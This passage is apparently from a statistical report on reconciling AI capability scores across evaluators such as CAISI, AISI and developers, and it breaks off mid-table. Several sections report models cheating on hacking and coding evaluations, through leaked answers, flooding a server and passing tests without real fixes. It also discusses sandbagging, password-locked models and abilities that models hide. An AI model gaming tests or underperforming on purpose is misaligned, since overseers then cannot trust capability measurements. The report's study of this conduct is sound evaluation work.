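The result also depends on which models are included. Epoch AI's comparison has one model per developer, which leaves out the 10-point gap it found for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding that gap to the seven would double the average to about 2.3 points and widen the interval to between −0.5 and 5.0. With only one model per developer, it is also impossible to tell whether one developer's scores run higher than another's. The 1.1-point average should not be applied to hacking tests, where scaffolds and token budgets matter much more than on multiple-choice questions.

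### Coding scores need more checking

SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, should be more informative about scaffolds and budgets. CAISI has said its scores there tend to be lower than other evaluators', but not by how much. The tables in its reports don't list the developers' own scores, so an analyst would have to get them from each developer's release documents. The table shows five of CAISI's scores and what to check before subtracting any of them from a developer's score.

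| Model | CAISI's score | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | Scaffold, which can move this model's score by up to 11 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.2% | Scaffold, which can move this model's score by up to 15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | Token budget, which CAISI capped at 500,000 weighted tokens |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% ± 2.8 | Number of tasks, which may be only about 250 |
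| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% ± 2.0 | Metric, which CAISI describes as test cases passed, not tasks solved |

The first two scores come from CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, and the scaffold ranges are Epoch AI's.

The number of tasks usually makes little difference. GLM-5.2's score corresponds to about 368 of 489 tasks, so on the full 500 it would have scored between 73.6% and 75.8%, depending on the 11 missing tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro may be an exception, because its standard error in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report is what about 250 tasks would give, while those of the other four models match 489. If CAISI did test V4 Pro on a subset, the analyst should compare scores on those tasks alone.

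V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 also appear in CAISI's earlier report on DeepSeek, with the same scores after rounding. The scores probably come from the same runs, so an analyst should count them once.

A large gap could easily come from the scaffold. The gap counts as an evaluator effect only if both organisations were trying to measure the same quantity. The developer may have been trying to get the highest score it could, while CAISI held conditions constant across models.

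### Paired results for dangerous capabilities

ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, comes closest to providing paired results for a dangerous capability. It awards up to 16 flags for each of 41 bugs, from reaching the faulty code to running an attacker's code (Lee and Brumley, 2026). Programs check every flag, so differences between human or AI graders can't affect the scores.

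The public leaderboard and CAISI have both scored Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* lists leaderboard averages of 9.90 flags out of 16 for Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 provides a third pair of scores, since CAISI tested it alone and then again with AISI for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

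| Model | First result | Second result | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Leaderboard, 61.9% | CAISI, 57.2% | −4.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Leaderboard, 34.4% | CAISI, 40.7% | +6.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, 21.4% | AISI and CAISI together, 24% | +2.6 |

CAISI scored Mythos Preview lower than the leaderboard did, but GPT-5.5 higher. A different way of counting flags would probably have moved both scores in the same direction, so it is unlikely to explain the gaps. CAISI and the leaderboard also seem to use the same measure. Epoch AI describes the leaderboard score as the average fraction of flags across runs. CAISI's standard errors, 0.9 to 1.1 points, are what 1,968 independent pass/fail results (41 bugs times 16 flags times three runs) would give, so CAISI probably averaged three runs as well.

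That calculation also suggests that CAISI's standard errors are too small. The 16 flags for one bug aren't independent, because a model that can't trigger the bug will miss nearly all the later flags too. The 2.6-point change for GLM-5.2 may well be due to chance, although the joint report doesn't explain it. CAISI took part in both tests, so the change isn't a comparison of two separate evaluators.

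The gaps for the other two models have several possible causes:

- **Different evaluators.** Anthropic ran all the Claude models on the leaderboard, and the benchmark's creators then verified the results, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. The Mythos Preview gap is therefore between Anthropic and CAISI, while the GPT-5.5 gap is probably between the benchmark's creators and CAISI.
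- **Different scaffolds.** GPT-5.5's leaderboard entry reached the highest tier on two bugs. Cheng and colleagues report that the only model besides Mythos Preview to reach it did so with a proprietary scaffold, so the entry probably used Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. CAISI used a scaffold tuned to match the benchmark's public version.
- **Different safeguards.** CAISI tested GPT-5.5 with its outer filters off. Lee and Brumley used the general public interface, where filters may have blocked some attempts.
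- **Different versions.** Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that some early judgments of Mythos Preview were about an earlier version than the April one, which AISI benchmarked.

With one model for each pair of evaluators and this many differences, neither gap is a usable estimate of an evaluator effect.

Other results cover the same models on different tasks. On the expert-level tasks in AISI's own collection, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview was 16.5 points ahead on CAISI's ExploitBench test, but GPT-5.5 was ahead on CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges, by 70.5% to 65.6%. The order changes between tasks even when one evaluator runs all the tests. The choice of tasks is therefore a likelier reason why the models rank differently on AISI's tasks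 and ExploitBench than a set-up at AISI that favours GPT-5.5.

In another example, the evaluators agree that Kimi K3 is ahead of GLM-5.2, but we can't tell from their scores whose set-up gets more out of a model. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, and averaged 17 steps against 11 on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 solved at least one challenge in a suite where GLM-5.2 solved none.

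These examples are not exhaustive, and none concerns biology. Developers' system cards, the reports they publish with new models, may contain more pairs. Joint exercises are another possible source. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says that three members of the international network of institutes ran the exercise's cybersecurity agent tests.

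### Partial pooling when few models overlap

With so few shared models, an evaluator can look extreme by luck. Partial pooling reduces this problem by pulling each estimate towards the group average. If an evaluator's raw estimate has standard error s, and true evaluator effects vary with standard deviation σ, the analyst keeps this share of the evaluator's distance from the average:

share kept = σ² / (σ² + s²)

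The between-evaluator variance is σ². Suppose σ is 3 points, and two evaluators both appear to score 9 points below the group average. The first tested only one model that the others also tested, so its estimate has a standard error of 6 points. The analyst keeps 9/(9 + 36), or 20%, of the gap and estimates an effect of −1.8 points. The second tested many models in common with the others and has a standard error of 2 points, so the analyst keeps 69% of the gap and estimates −6.2 points. If the first evaluator really does score 9 points low, testing more shared models will reduce its standard error, and the analyst will keep more of the gap.

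Jackman's model did almost no partial pooling. Jackman assumed in advance that house effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Morgan's estimate had a standard error of about 0.9, so by this formula the model kept about 99% of it. That was reasonable with an average of 13 polls per firm, but AI evaluators may share only one or two models.

The seven GPQA gaps, by contrast, vary so little that chance could account for most of the spread, so σ might be close to zero. Partial pooling would then move Meta's gap of +2.8 points for Llama 4 Maverick most of the way to the average of +1.1.

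Partial pooling can go wrong in two ways. With three or four evaluators, the data provide little information about σ, so the analyst's starting assumption largely determines how far the estimates move. The group average may also be the wrong target for the estimates. If most of the group are developers testing their own models, a government institute with a much smaller token budget may really differ from them, and partial pooling would hide some of that difference. It would be better to pool similar evaluators, or to include the budget in the statistical model so that the estimates move towards what is typical for that budget.

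### Effects that depend on the model

An average evaluator effect is of little use if the effect varies greatly between models. A good example is Lee and Brumley's test of nine models with and without automatic reminders, which they call nudges. The software reminded a model to submit its work if it hadn't done so for 50 turns, to wrap up when it had used 75% of its turns, and to continue if it stopped early. Lee and Brumley counted the bugs for which each model built at least one of the basic tools of an attack inside the browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain such attacks.

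| Model | Without reminders | With reminders | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 | +9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 | +2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 | −8 |

The average change was only +0.6 bugs, but the standard deviation was 4.4. If one evaluator used reminders and another didn't, an analyst who compared their averages would find almost no evaluator effect, even though GPT-5.5 and Gemini swapped ranks. Some of Gemini's fall came from failed requests to the model, which roughly tripled and ended some attempts early, rather than from its response to the reminders.

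Interactions also determine how many shared models an analyst needs. Suppose γ is independent between two evaluators and has a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds for each. Even with unlimited questions, the gap between the evaluators then varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71. The average gap has a standard error of 0.71 divided by the square root of the number of shared models.

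| Shared models | Standard error of the average gap, in log-odds | Roughly, in points near a 50% score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 12 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 2.5 |

Running one shared model ten times doesn't help with this, though repeated runs do help the analyst distinguish interactions from chance. Running two shared models five times each would usually be more informative than running one ten times.

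### Effects that change over time

Evaluator effects can also drift as evaluators change their software or get better at elicitation. An analyst can borrow Jackman's equation for voter support and apply it to the evaluator effect instead:

η(this month) ~ Normal(η(last month), ω²)

If ω is 0.1 in log-odds, a year of drift has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √12, or about 0.35. A shift that large would move a score of 50% to about 59%, so old comparisons should count less than recent ones.

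Unlike pollsters, who cannot poll last year's electorate again, AI evaluators can keep the weights of an open model and rerun the same tasks after each change to their set-up. Any change in the score then comes from the set-up or from chance. This is harder with closed models, because developers update and withdraw them. Tests on an old open model may also fail to show the effect of improvements that help only newer models, such as larger token budgets, so evaluators should add a recent model from time to time.

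### Chains of overlap

Two evaluators that share no models can still be compared through a third that shares models with both. Suppose A's scores are 5 points lower than B's on the models they share, with a standard error of 2 points, and B's scores are 3 points higher than C's on a different group of models, with a standard error of 3. A's scores are then about 2 points lower than C's, with a standard error of √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points. A chain of five links with standard errors of 3 points each would have a standard error of 6.7, so a long chain is rarely useful.

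Linking two evaluators requires shared tasks as well as shared models. Irregular's tests of Kimi K3 therefore don't link Irregular to AISI and CAISI, unless the evaluators also shared tasks that haven't been named publicly. The links should also use models of similar age. If evaluators A and B share only old models and B and C share only new ones, adding the A-B and B-C gaps assumes that B's effect is the same for both generations.

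If A and C also share some models, the analyst can check the chained estimate against a direct comparison. Suppose the direct comparison puts A 12 points above C, while the chain puts A 2 points below. If the direct gap has a standard error of 3 points, the 14-point disagreement is about three times its standard error of 4.7 points. Chance is unlikely to explain this, so the analyst should look for interactions or a mismatch in the set-ups before using any of the three estimates.

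If no chain of shared models connects two groups of evaluators, the data contain no information about the systematic difference between the groups, even if the software gives an estimate.

### Software for fitting the model

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at AISI, 2025) introduced an open-source package for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to AI test results, so analysts don't need to write the software from scratch. A hierarchical model groups the results, for example by task within a domain, and applies partial pooling across the groups. Because the model is also Bayesian, the analyst states a starting assumption, called a prior, for each unknown quantity, and the software combines it with the data.

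One of their examples comes close to what an evaluator comparison needs. Luettgau and colleagues analysed 11,650 results from four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, and varied how much reasoning two of the models did. In simplified form, their equation is

log-odds of success = model + difficulty level + task + (reasoning effect × amount of reasoning)

To estimate evaluator effects, an analyst would add a term for the evaluator and another for each pairing of evaluator and model. The analyst would also need to account for repeated attempts at the same task. On most GAIA tasks, a model passed either every attempt or none, so ten attempts at one task provide much less information than single attempts at ten tasks. Luettgau and colleagues used a version of the statistical model that gives each task its own success rate. ExploitBench's related flags need similar treatment.

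Analysts should check the priors in the examples before copying them. Several assume that the standard deviation between groups is probably below 0.2 in log-odds, or about 5 points near a score of 50%. Thousands of answers can override that assumption, but an analyst who used it for evaluators with only three shared models would shrink a real difference of 15 points to almost nothing. It is safer to try several priors and report how much the estimates change.

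They also treat two models as performing equally well if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is risky because an evaluator with very little data has a very wide interval, which could contain almost any other interval. To claim that two evaluators have similar effects, the analyst should calculate an interval for the difference between those effects and show that it excludes any difference large enough to matter.

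A 2026 follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares this approach with three simpler ways to calculate uncertainty. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates, which could make models look different when they weren't. The strongest alternative was the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the reasoning effect were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

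That stability would help in comparing evaluators, where data are scarce, but a stable estimate can still be wrong, because a strong prior keeps it steady even when the prior is mistaken. Checks like Bulut's, which simulate results with known effects, are therefore worth running here too, using the real pattern of which evaluators tested which models.

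## Choosing a reference point when the true capability is unknown

Suppose three organisations test one model on the same attack tasks, all aiming to measure its maximum performance, and chance variation is small enough to ignore. The developer reports that the model solves 30% of the tasks, an independent tester reports 42%, and a government institute reports 50%. The three have found similar gaps on many other models, so the analyst knows that the tester's results are usually about 12 points above the developer's and the institute's about 8 points above the tester's. But the developer's policy requires extra protections for any model that can solve 45% of the tasks, and the gaps don't show whether this model can.

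### Why overlapping tests reveal only differences

In the equation from earlier sections, the log-odds of success are θ − δ + η: the model's ability, minus the task's difficulty, plus the evaluator effect. Add any constant c to the ability of every model and subtract it from every evaluator effect:

(θ + c) − δ + (η − c) = θ − δ + η

The constant cancels, so the prediction for every model, task and evaluator stays the same. Two sets of values that make identical predictions fit any data equally well, so we can't choose between them by running more overlapping tests.

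The table shows four such sets for the invented example, in percentage points for simplicity.

| If the model can really solve | Developer's effect | Tester's effect | Institute's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | +12 | +20 |
| 41% | −11 | +1 | +9 |
| 50% | −20 | −8 | 0 |
| 60% | −30 | −18 | −10 |

Every row reproduces the reported 30%, 42% and 50%. The gaps between evaluators are also the same in every row, which is why overlapping tests can measure them. Comparisons between models don't depend on the reference point either, because c raises both models' estimates equally. The analyst needs a reference point only to judge absolute levels, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold.

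Statistical software can hide the problem. If the analyst gives each evaluator effect a prior centred on zero, the software will return an estimate near 41% with a plausible-looking interval, even though the reference point comes from the prior rather than the data.

### Four ways to fix the zero point

| Choice | Estimate | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the effects average to zero | About 41% | Errors that are as likely to raise scores as to lower them |
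| Trust one evaluator | 30%, 42% or 50% | Evidence that its set-up achieves what the target requires |
| Use a case with a known answer | Whatever the case implies | A case that responds to testing as the real model does |
| Assume that weak elicitation only lowers scores | At least 50% | No leaked answers, lenient grading or helpful setup errors |

Polling gives some idea of how well the zero-average assumption works. It failed in Jackman's Australian polls, where the 95% interval for the average house effect ran from −4.3 to −1.2 points. The three telephone pollsters alone averaged −1.3, with an interval that just included zero. *Bias and excess variance in election polling* (Tierney and Volfovsky, 2024) found no systematic lean towards either party across state-level contests in the United States, but polls overstated Democratic support by about 2 points in the 2016 and 2020 presidential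 elections. Errors can therefore average out over many elections even if all the polls in one election err in the same direction.

The assumption looks weaker for AI evaluators that want to measure maximum performance, since a poor prompt or a small budget usually lowers the score. The average also depends on which evaluators are in the group. A fourth evaluator that copied the developer's set-up and also got 30% would lower the average to 38%.

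Trusting one evaluator makes sense if its set-up has strengths such as a large token budget, access without safeguards and a grader with known error rates. The analyst should settle on the criteria before seeing the scores, so that the scores don't influence the choice of evaluator. If the target is standard performance, one evaluator can be the reference by definition, because capability then means whatever that evaluator's standard set-up would measure. If the target is maximum performance, trusting one evaluator assumes that nobody could get more out of the model than that evaluator did, which is a much stronger claim.

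One evaluator can set the reference point by testing a model outside the comparison whose true capability is known. Suppose the institute tests a specially built model that can solve 60% of the tasks, and measures 54%. In log-odds, the institute's effect is −0.25. Removing that effect from the institute's 50% result for the real model gives 56%. Because the gaps between evaluators are already known, this one test also determines the developer's and the tester's effects.

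If weak elicitation is the only source of error, every score is too low or exactly right, so the model can solve at least 50%. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish capability results as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them. Scores can fall well below true capability. AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Tests can't supply an upper bound, partly because a model that hides an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it, according to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026).

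The highest score also tends to be too high by chance, as it does when a team picks the best of several set-ups. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), which estimates the best performance obtainable from a pool of 21 models, has to correct for this. If three identical evaluators each had a standard error of 5 points, the highest of their scores would be about 4 points too high on average. The claim "at least 50%" is therefore safe only when chance variation is small, or when the analyst first subtracts a margin for it.

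With a threshold of 45%, whether the developer must add protections depends on the choice of reference. With a threshold of 25%, all four approaches would give the same answer here, so the analyst wouldn't need to choose. This is worth checking before arguing about the reference. When the answers differ and the target is maximum performance, the zero-average assumption seems the hardest to defend, because it treats the most successful elicitation as an error to correct.

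### A one-sided model from economics

Economists have a similar problem when they estimate how much a firm could produce from given resources. They see only what firms actually produce, which is usually less because of waste. Stochastic frontier analysis, which *An entropy-adjusted invariant likelihood for incidental parameters* (2026) traces to work by Aigner and colleagues in 1977, describes each firm's output with an equation that also fits AI evaluations:

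result = best achievable − shortfall + noise

The shortfall is never negative, while noise can be positive or negative. For an AI model, the best achievable result is its maximum performance, and the shortfall is the part of that performance an evaluator failed to elicit. The equation doesn't suit standard or deployed performance, because a better scaffold or the removal of safeguards can raise a score above those targets.

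The method uses the shape of the distribution of results to separate shortfalls from noise. Noise scatters results evenly in both directions, but shortfalls only lower them, which makes the tail below the average longer than the tail above it. If the longer tail is above the average, the standard method estimates that the shortfalls don't vary, as *Nonparametric Tests of Tail Behavior in Stochastic Frontier Models* (2020) explains. The estimate of the best achievable result is then the ordinary average.

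Three results give almost no information about the shape of the distribution of shortfalls. In the invented example, a simple version of the method matches the average, spread and skew of 30%, 42% and 50%. It estimates the best achievable result at 47% if shortfalls follow the positive half of a bell curve, and at 45% if they follow an exponential curve, in which larger shortfalls are steadily rarer. Both estimates are below the institute's 50% because the method attributes part of that score to noise. If the tester had reported 38% instead of 42%, the longer tail would be above the average and the estimate would drop to 39%.

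A reliable answer takes far more data. Suppose the shortfalls follow half a bell curve, and the full curve is three times as wide as the noise. An analyst would need roughly 50 results before the skew was typically two standard errors from zero. If the full curve were only as wide as the noise, the analyst would need about 1,300. Results for many models can count towards the total, but each new model adds another unknown capability to estimate.

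Each model also needs results from at least three evaluators. If two evaluators draw their errors from the same distribution, the difference between their scores is equally likely to be positive or negative, so we can't use it to tell whether errors raise or lower scores. *An entropy-adjusted invariant likelihood* shows, for the economic version of this problem, that a third result per unit makes the direction of the errors detectable.

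More data won't reveal a shortfall that never varies. *An entropy-adjusted invariant likelihood* notes that persistent inefficiency can't be separated from a firm's own effect. Similarly, if every evaluator's tools miss the same 10 points of a model's ability, the method will estimate that ability 10 points too low. The estimated frontier may therefore be well below what a more inventive attacker could reach.

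The assumed shape of the shortfall matters even in large datasets. In simulations reported in *Technical efficiency and inefficiency* (2019), Kumbhakar, Peresetsky and colleagues found that assuming the wrong shape could produce efficiency rankings that had little relation to the true ones, or were even negatively correlated with them in parts of the data. *Stochastic Frontier Analysis with Generalized Errors* (2020) adds that researchers rarely check these assumptions, and that quite different assumptions can fit the same data about equally well. For now, the method is more useful to AI evaluators for stating clearly what "at least 50%" assumes than for calculating a better number.

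### Errors that raise scores

The one-sided assumption fails if an evaluator's mistakes can raise a score, which has happened many times. CAISI found that agents had discovered an answer accidentally left in a configuration file for Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. GPT-5 also found answers or walkthroughs for Cybench challenges on the internet. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a specific flaw to send a server into an infinite loop. It instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grading software counted this as a success.

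Cheating often has only a small effect on scores. CAISI found that o4-mini had passed the tests for 5 of 498 software bugs without properly fixing them, which added about one point to its score. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, although attempts were much more common.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on its hacking tests. The Decoder gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that to its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in those results.

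Cheating had a much larger effect on one test of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon in hours of human work.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

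METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. An analyst who took the highest one as a lower bound would conclude that the model can handle tasks of at least 270 hours, which METR's other evidence doesn't support. But 11.3 hours could be too low, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating.

Lenient graders raise scores too, especially when real successes are rare, as the error-rate calculations showed. Setup errors also raise scores, even in carefully built tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on its Zero Energy network, built it with the security firm SpecterOps and had the UK's National Cyber Security Centre review the design, but GPT-6.2 Astra still got extra access by mistake.

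Errors that raise scores are usually easier to find than errors that lower them, because the transcript of a success shows how the model succeeded, while a failure doesn't show what a better set-up would have achieved. Before using the highest score as a lower bound, the analyst should therefore ask the evaluator that reported it to audit the model's successes.

Suppose the institute does this and finds that leaked answers account for 6 of its 50 points. Counting those tasks as failures gives 44%, and leaving them out gives 44/94, or 47%. The safe lower bound is now 44%, just below the developer's threshold. The institute could resolve the uncertainty by removing the leaks and rerunning the affected tasks.

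An audit won't catch every error. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to train a model on. A model could then solve the benchmark without cheating and still do worse on real attacks. All three evaluators would overestimate its real-world capability, and nothing in the transcripts would look wrong.

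### Models with a known but hidden ability

Researchers can test an elicitation method against a known answer by hiding an ability in a model and measuring how much of it the method recovers. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained capable models to imitate much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. The score with the password is the known answer. The researchers then tried to get the same performance without the password, mainly by training the models further.

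On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often recovered hidden ability in other subjects, even when those subjects had different passwords.

Elicitation was less reliable without good examples. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability but did worse on mathematics. The locked model was imitating a model so bad at mathematics that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Evaluators could have the same trouble with a dangerous ability that exceeds what their own experts can demonstrate.

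A trusted organisation could set the zero point for a group of evaluators by building a locked model and sending it to each of them. The evaluators shouldn't know which model it is, or they might work harder on it than on others. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar blind test. One team builds a set of models, some of which underperform on purpose, and another team investigates them without knowing how they were trained. To win outright, the investigators must assign a probability of underperforming on purpose of at least 90% to every model that does so and no more than 50% to every honest model, with understandable evidence for each accusation. The limit for honest models matters for evaluators too, because a method that reports hidden abilities in every model would be useless.

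Results from locked models probably make elicitation look easier than it is for natural abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password creates a simple on-off rule, while a natural ability may depend on context in more complicated ways. They also trained the models specifically on the hidden task, which may make the ability easier to bring out. When they trained small models to be locked from the start, instead of adding the lock afterwards, unlocking took two to four times as much data. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that success on an easily unlocked model is weak evidence that a method will work on more capable models.

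In the invented example, the institute missed 6 points of the locked model's ability. If natural abilities are harder to bring out, it probably missed more of the real model's, which would make 56% too low. The locked model's known ability also includes only what the right prompt can reveal, and better tools or further training could raise the real model's score further. The locked models in the 2024 study are a poor test of prompting, because Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make them resist it. An evaluator that can only prompt a model would need a locked model that resists prompting better.

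An evaluator's failure on a password-locked model is more informative than its success. If an evaluator can't recover an ability hidden by a simple password, there is little reason to trust the low scores it gives other models.

### Could real-world performance play the part of election day?

Tierney and Volfovsky describe an election result as a "peek" at a hidden process and say that such peeks rarely, if ever, happen in other applied fields.

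Real attacks are much weaker evidence of an AI model's capability. If criminals use a model to break into ten companies, investigators may learn about the ten successes but not the failed attempts, so they can't calculate a success rate. The attackers' own skills may also have contributed. Most customers use a model with its safeguards on, so the record of attacks reflects deployed performance more than maximum performance. A lack of attacks may only mean that nobody capable has tried.

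If all the evaluators report that a model can't complete a certain kind of attack, a single confirmed case of the model doing so without expert help shows that they all underestimated it. But that case isn't enough to determine how far each score should move.

Later tests of the same model are more like an election result. Suppose a developer releases a model's weights, and a year later a team with better tools gets the model to solve 63% of the original tasks. If an audit finds no leaks or grading errors, the developer's original result was at least 33 percentage points too low, the tester's at least 21 and the institute's at least 13. Polls are harder to check this way because voters can change their minds before election day, while a model's saved weights stay the same. Tierney and Volfovsky show that with a simpler method, which candidate the polls appear to have favoured can depend on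 how many days of polling the analyst includes.

The later result is still a lower bound, since someone may do better in the following year. It also arrives too late for the original release decision, so its main use is to correct the evaluators' next results, much as Jackman proposed using the 2004 house effects to calibrate polls in the next Australian campaign. This works only if the evaluators miss about as much of the new model's ability as they did of the old one's, and an evaluator that has learned from the later team's methods should miss less.

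## Allowing for selective reporting and conflicts of interest

All the corrections so far start from published scores. But evaluators choose which tests to run and which results to publish, and those choices can mislead readers even if every published score is accurate.

### What an evaluator effect can't correct

Three problems can affect a developer's results. Score bias means a score is too high or too low for the test it came from, perhaps because of a generous scaffold. Test selection means the scores are right, but the developer has chosen to publish the tests on which its model does unusually well. Missing results means the developer has published nothing on a subject such as hacking.

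An evaluator effect estimated on shared tests corrects only score bias. To see why, let u be how much better a model does on a particular test than its overall ability θ would suggest. When evaluators A and B run the same test on the same model, the gap between their scores in log-odds is, apart from chance,

(θ + u − δ + η for A) − (θ + u − δ + η for B) = η for A − η for B

The u cancels, so the gap can't show whether A has picked tests with a high u.

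Suppose two models are equally good overall, but the gap between them varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 6 points. The developer of one model runs ten tests and publishes the four that favour it most. On average, its model will lead by 5.4 points on those four. If an independent tester reruns them and reproduces every score, the estimated evaluator effect is zero, and the correction removes none of that lead.

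### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight?

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 on 21 benchmarks. V4 Pro won 8 and lost 13, mostly by small margins. On the 20 scored out of 100, it was 1 point ahead on average. CAISI based the two-month figure on this data, which it interpreted as showing V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It based the eight-month figure on its own nine benchmarks, where V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5.

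DeepSeek wrote that V4 Pro fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, and estimated a lag of 3 to 6 months. It never claimed to be only two months behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* also reads DeepSeek's paper as conceding a lag of about half a year. The two organisations' own estimates therefore differ by two to five months, not six.

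The table compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on CAISI's nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | V4 Pro's lead, in points | Lead in DeepSeek's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 63% | 46% | −17 | Not included |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 60% | 44% | −16 | Not included |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% | −14 | Not included |
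| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 79% | 74% | −5 | −0.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% | −1 | −1.2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95% | 96% | +1 | Not included |
| FrontierScience (science) | 72% | 74% | +2 | Not included |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94% | 96% | +2 | Not included |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% | +5 | Not included |

Almost all the disagreement comes from the top three rows. On the other six benchmarks, V4 Pro is 0.7 points ahead on average, much as in DeepSeek's table. The disagreement on those three has several possible explanations.

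**Selection by DeepSeek.** DeepSeek doesn't seem to have been very selective in choosing benchmarks, since it published 13 losses to Opus 4.6. Its main table also lists V4 Pro's 67.9% on the original Terminal-Bench 2.0, although the model scored about 72% on a verified subset. DeepSeek couldn't have reported PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. But it could have reported ARC-AGI-2, a well-known benchmark, and its main comparison includes no hacking test.

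**Contamination.** A benchmark is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. CAISI describes PortBench and its version of ARC-AGI-2 as uncontaminated, and V4 Pro did badly on both. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open-weight models were about 8–10 months behind closed models on private benchmarks but only 4–6 months behind on public ones. Contamination would explain this, but so would developers training their models for the kinds of task in public benchmarks. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 also test different skills from the rest of CAISI's suite, so we can't tell from these two results whether privacy or content matters more. A better test would be to write new questions in the style of a public benchmark and see whether V4 Pro's score falls more than its rivals' do.

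CAISI's token cap for SWE-bench Verified may be part of the reason why V4 Pro scored 7 points lower with CAISI than with DeepSeek. DeepSeek let its coding agent take up to 500 steps, with up to 512,000 tokens of history in view. An agent that used all of this, with its history growing steadily, would read about 128 million tokens. CAISI weights re-read tokens at 2%, so these would count as about 2.6 million, five times its cap, though few bug fixes would need so many.

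The token cap applied to every model, so it affects the lag only if it hurt V4 Pro more than the others. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by more in CAISI's SWE-bench results than in DeepSeek's, but chance could explain a difference of that size. Token caps also can't explain the ARC-AGI-2 result, because CAISI lists them only for its coding and hacking tests.

CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the benchmark's organisers, but this probably didn't hurt V4 Pro in particular. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* pointed out that CAISI's scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were both about 6 points below the official ones. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 61.3% for V4 Pro, but that is for a version released in August, and CAISI tested the April preview.

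CAISI weights its five domains equally. Cyber and abstract reasoning each have only one of the nine benchmarks, so CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 count for 20% each. PortBench counts for 10%. V4 Pro did worst on these three benchmarks, which together carry half the weight.

| How to average the nine gaps | V4 Pro's average lead over Opus 4.6, in points |
|---|---|
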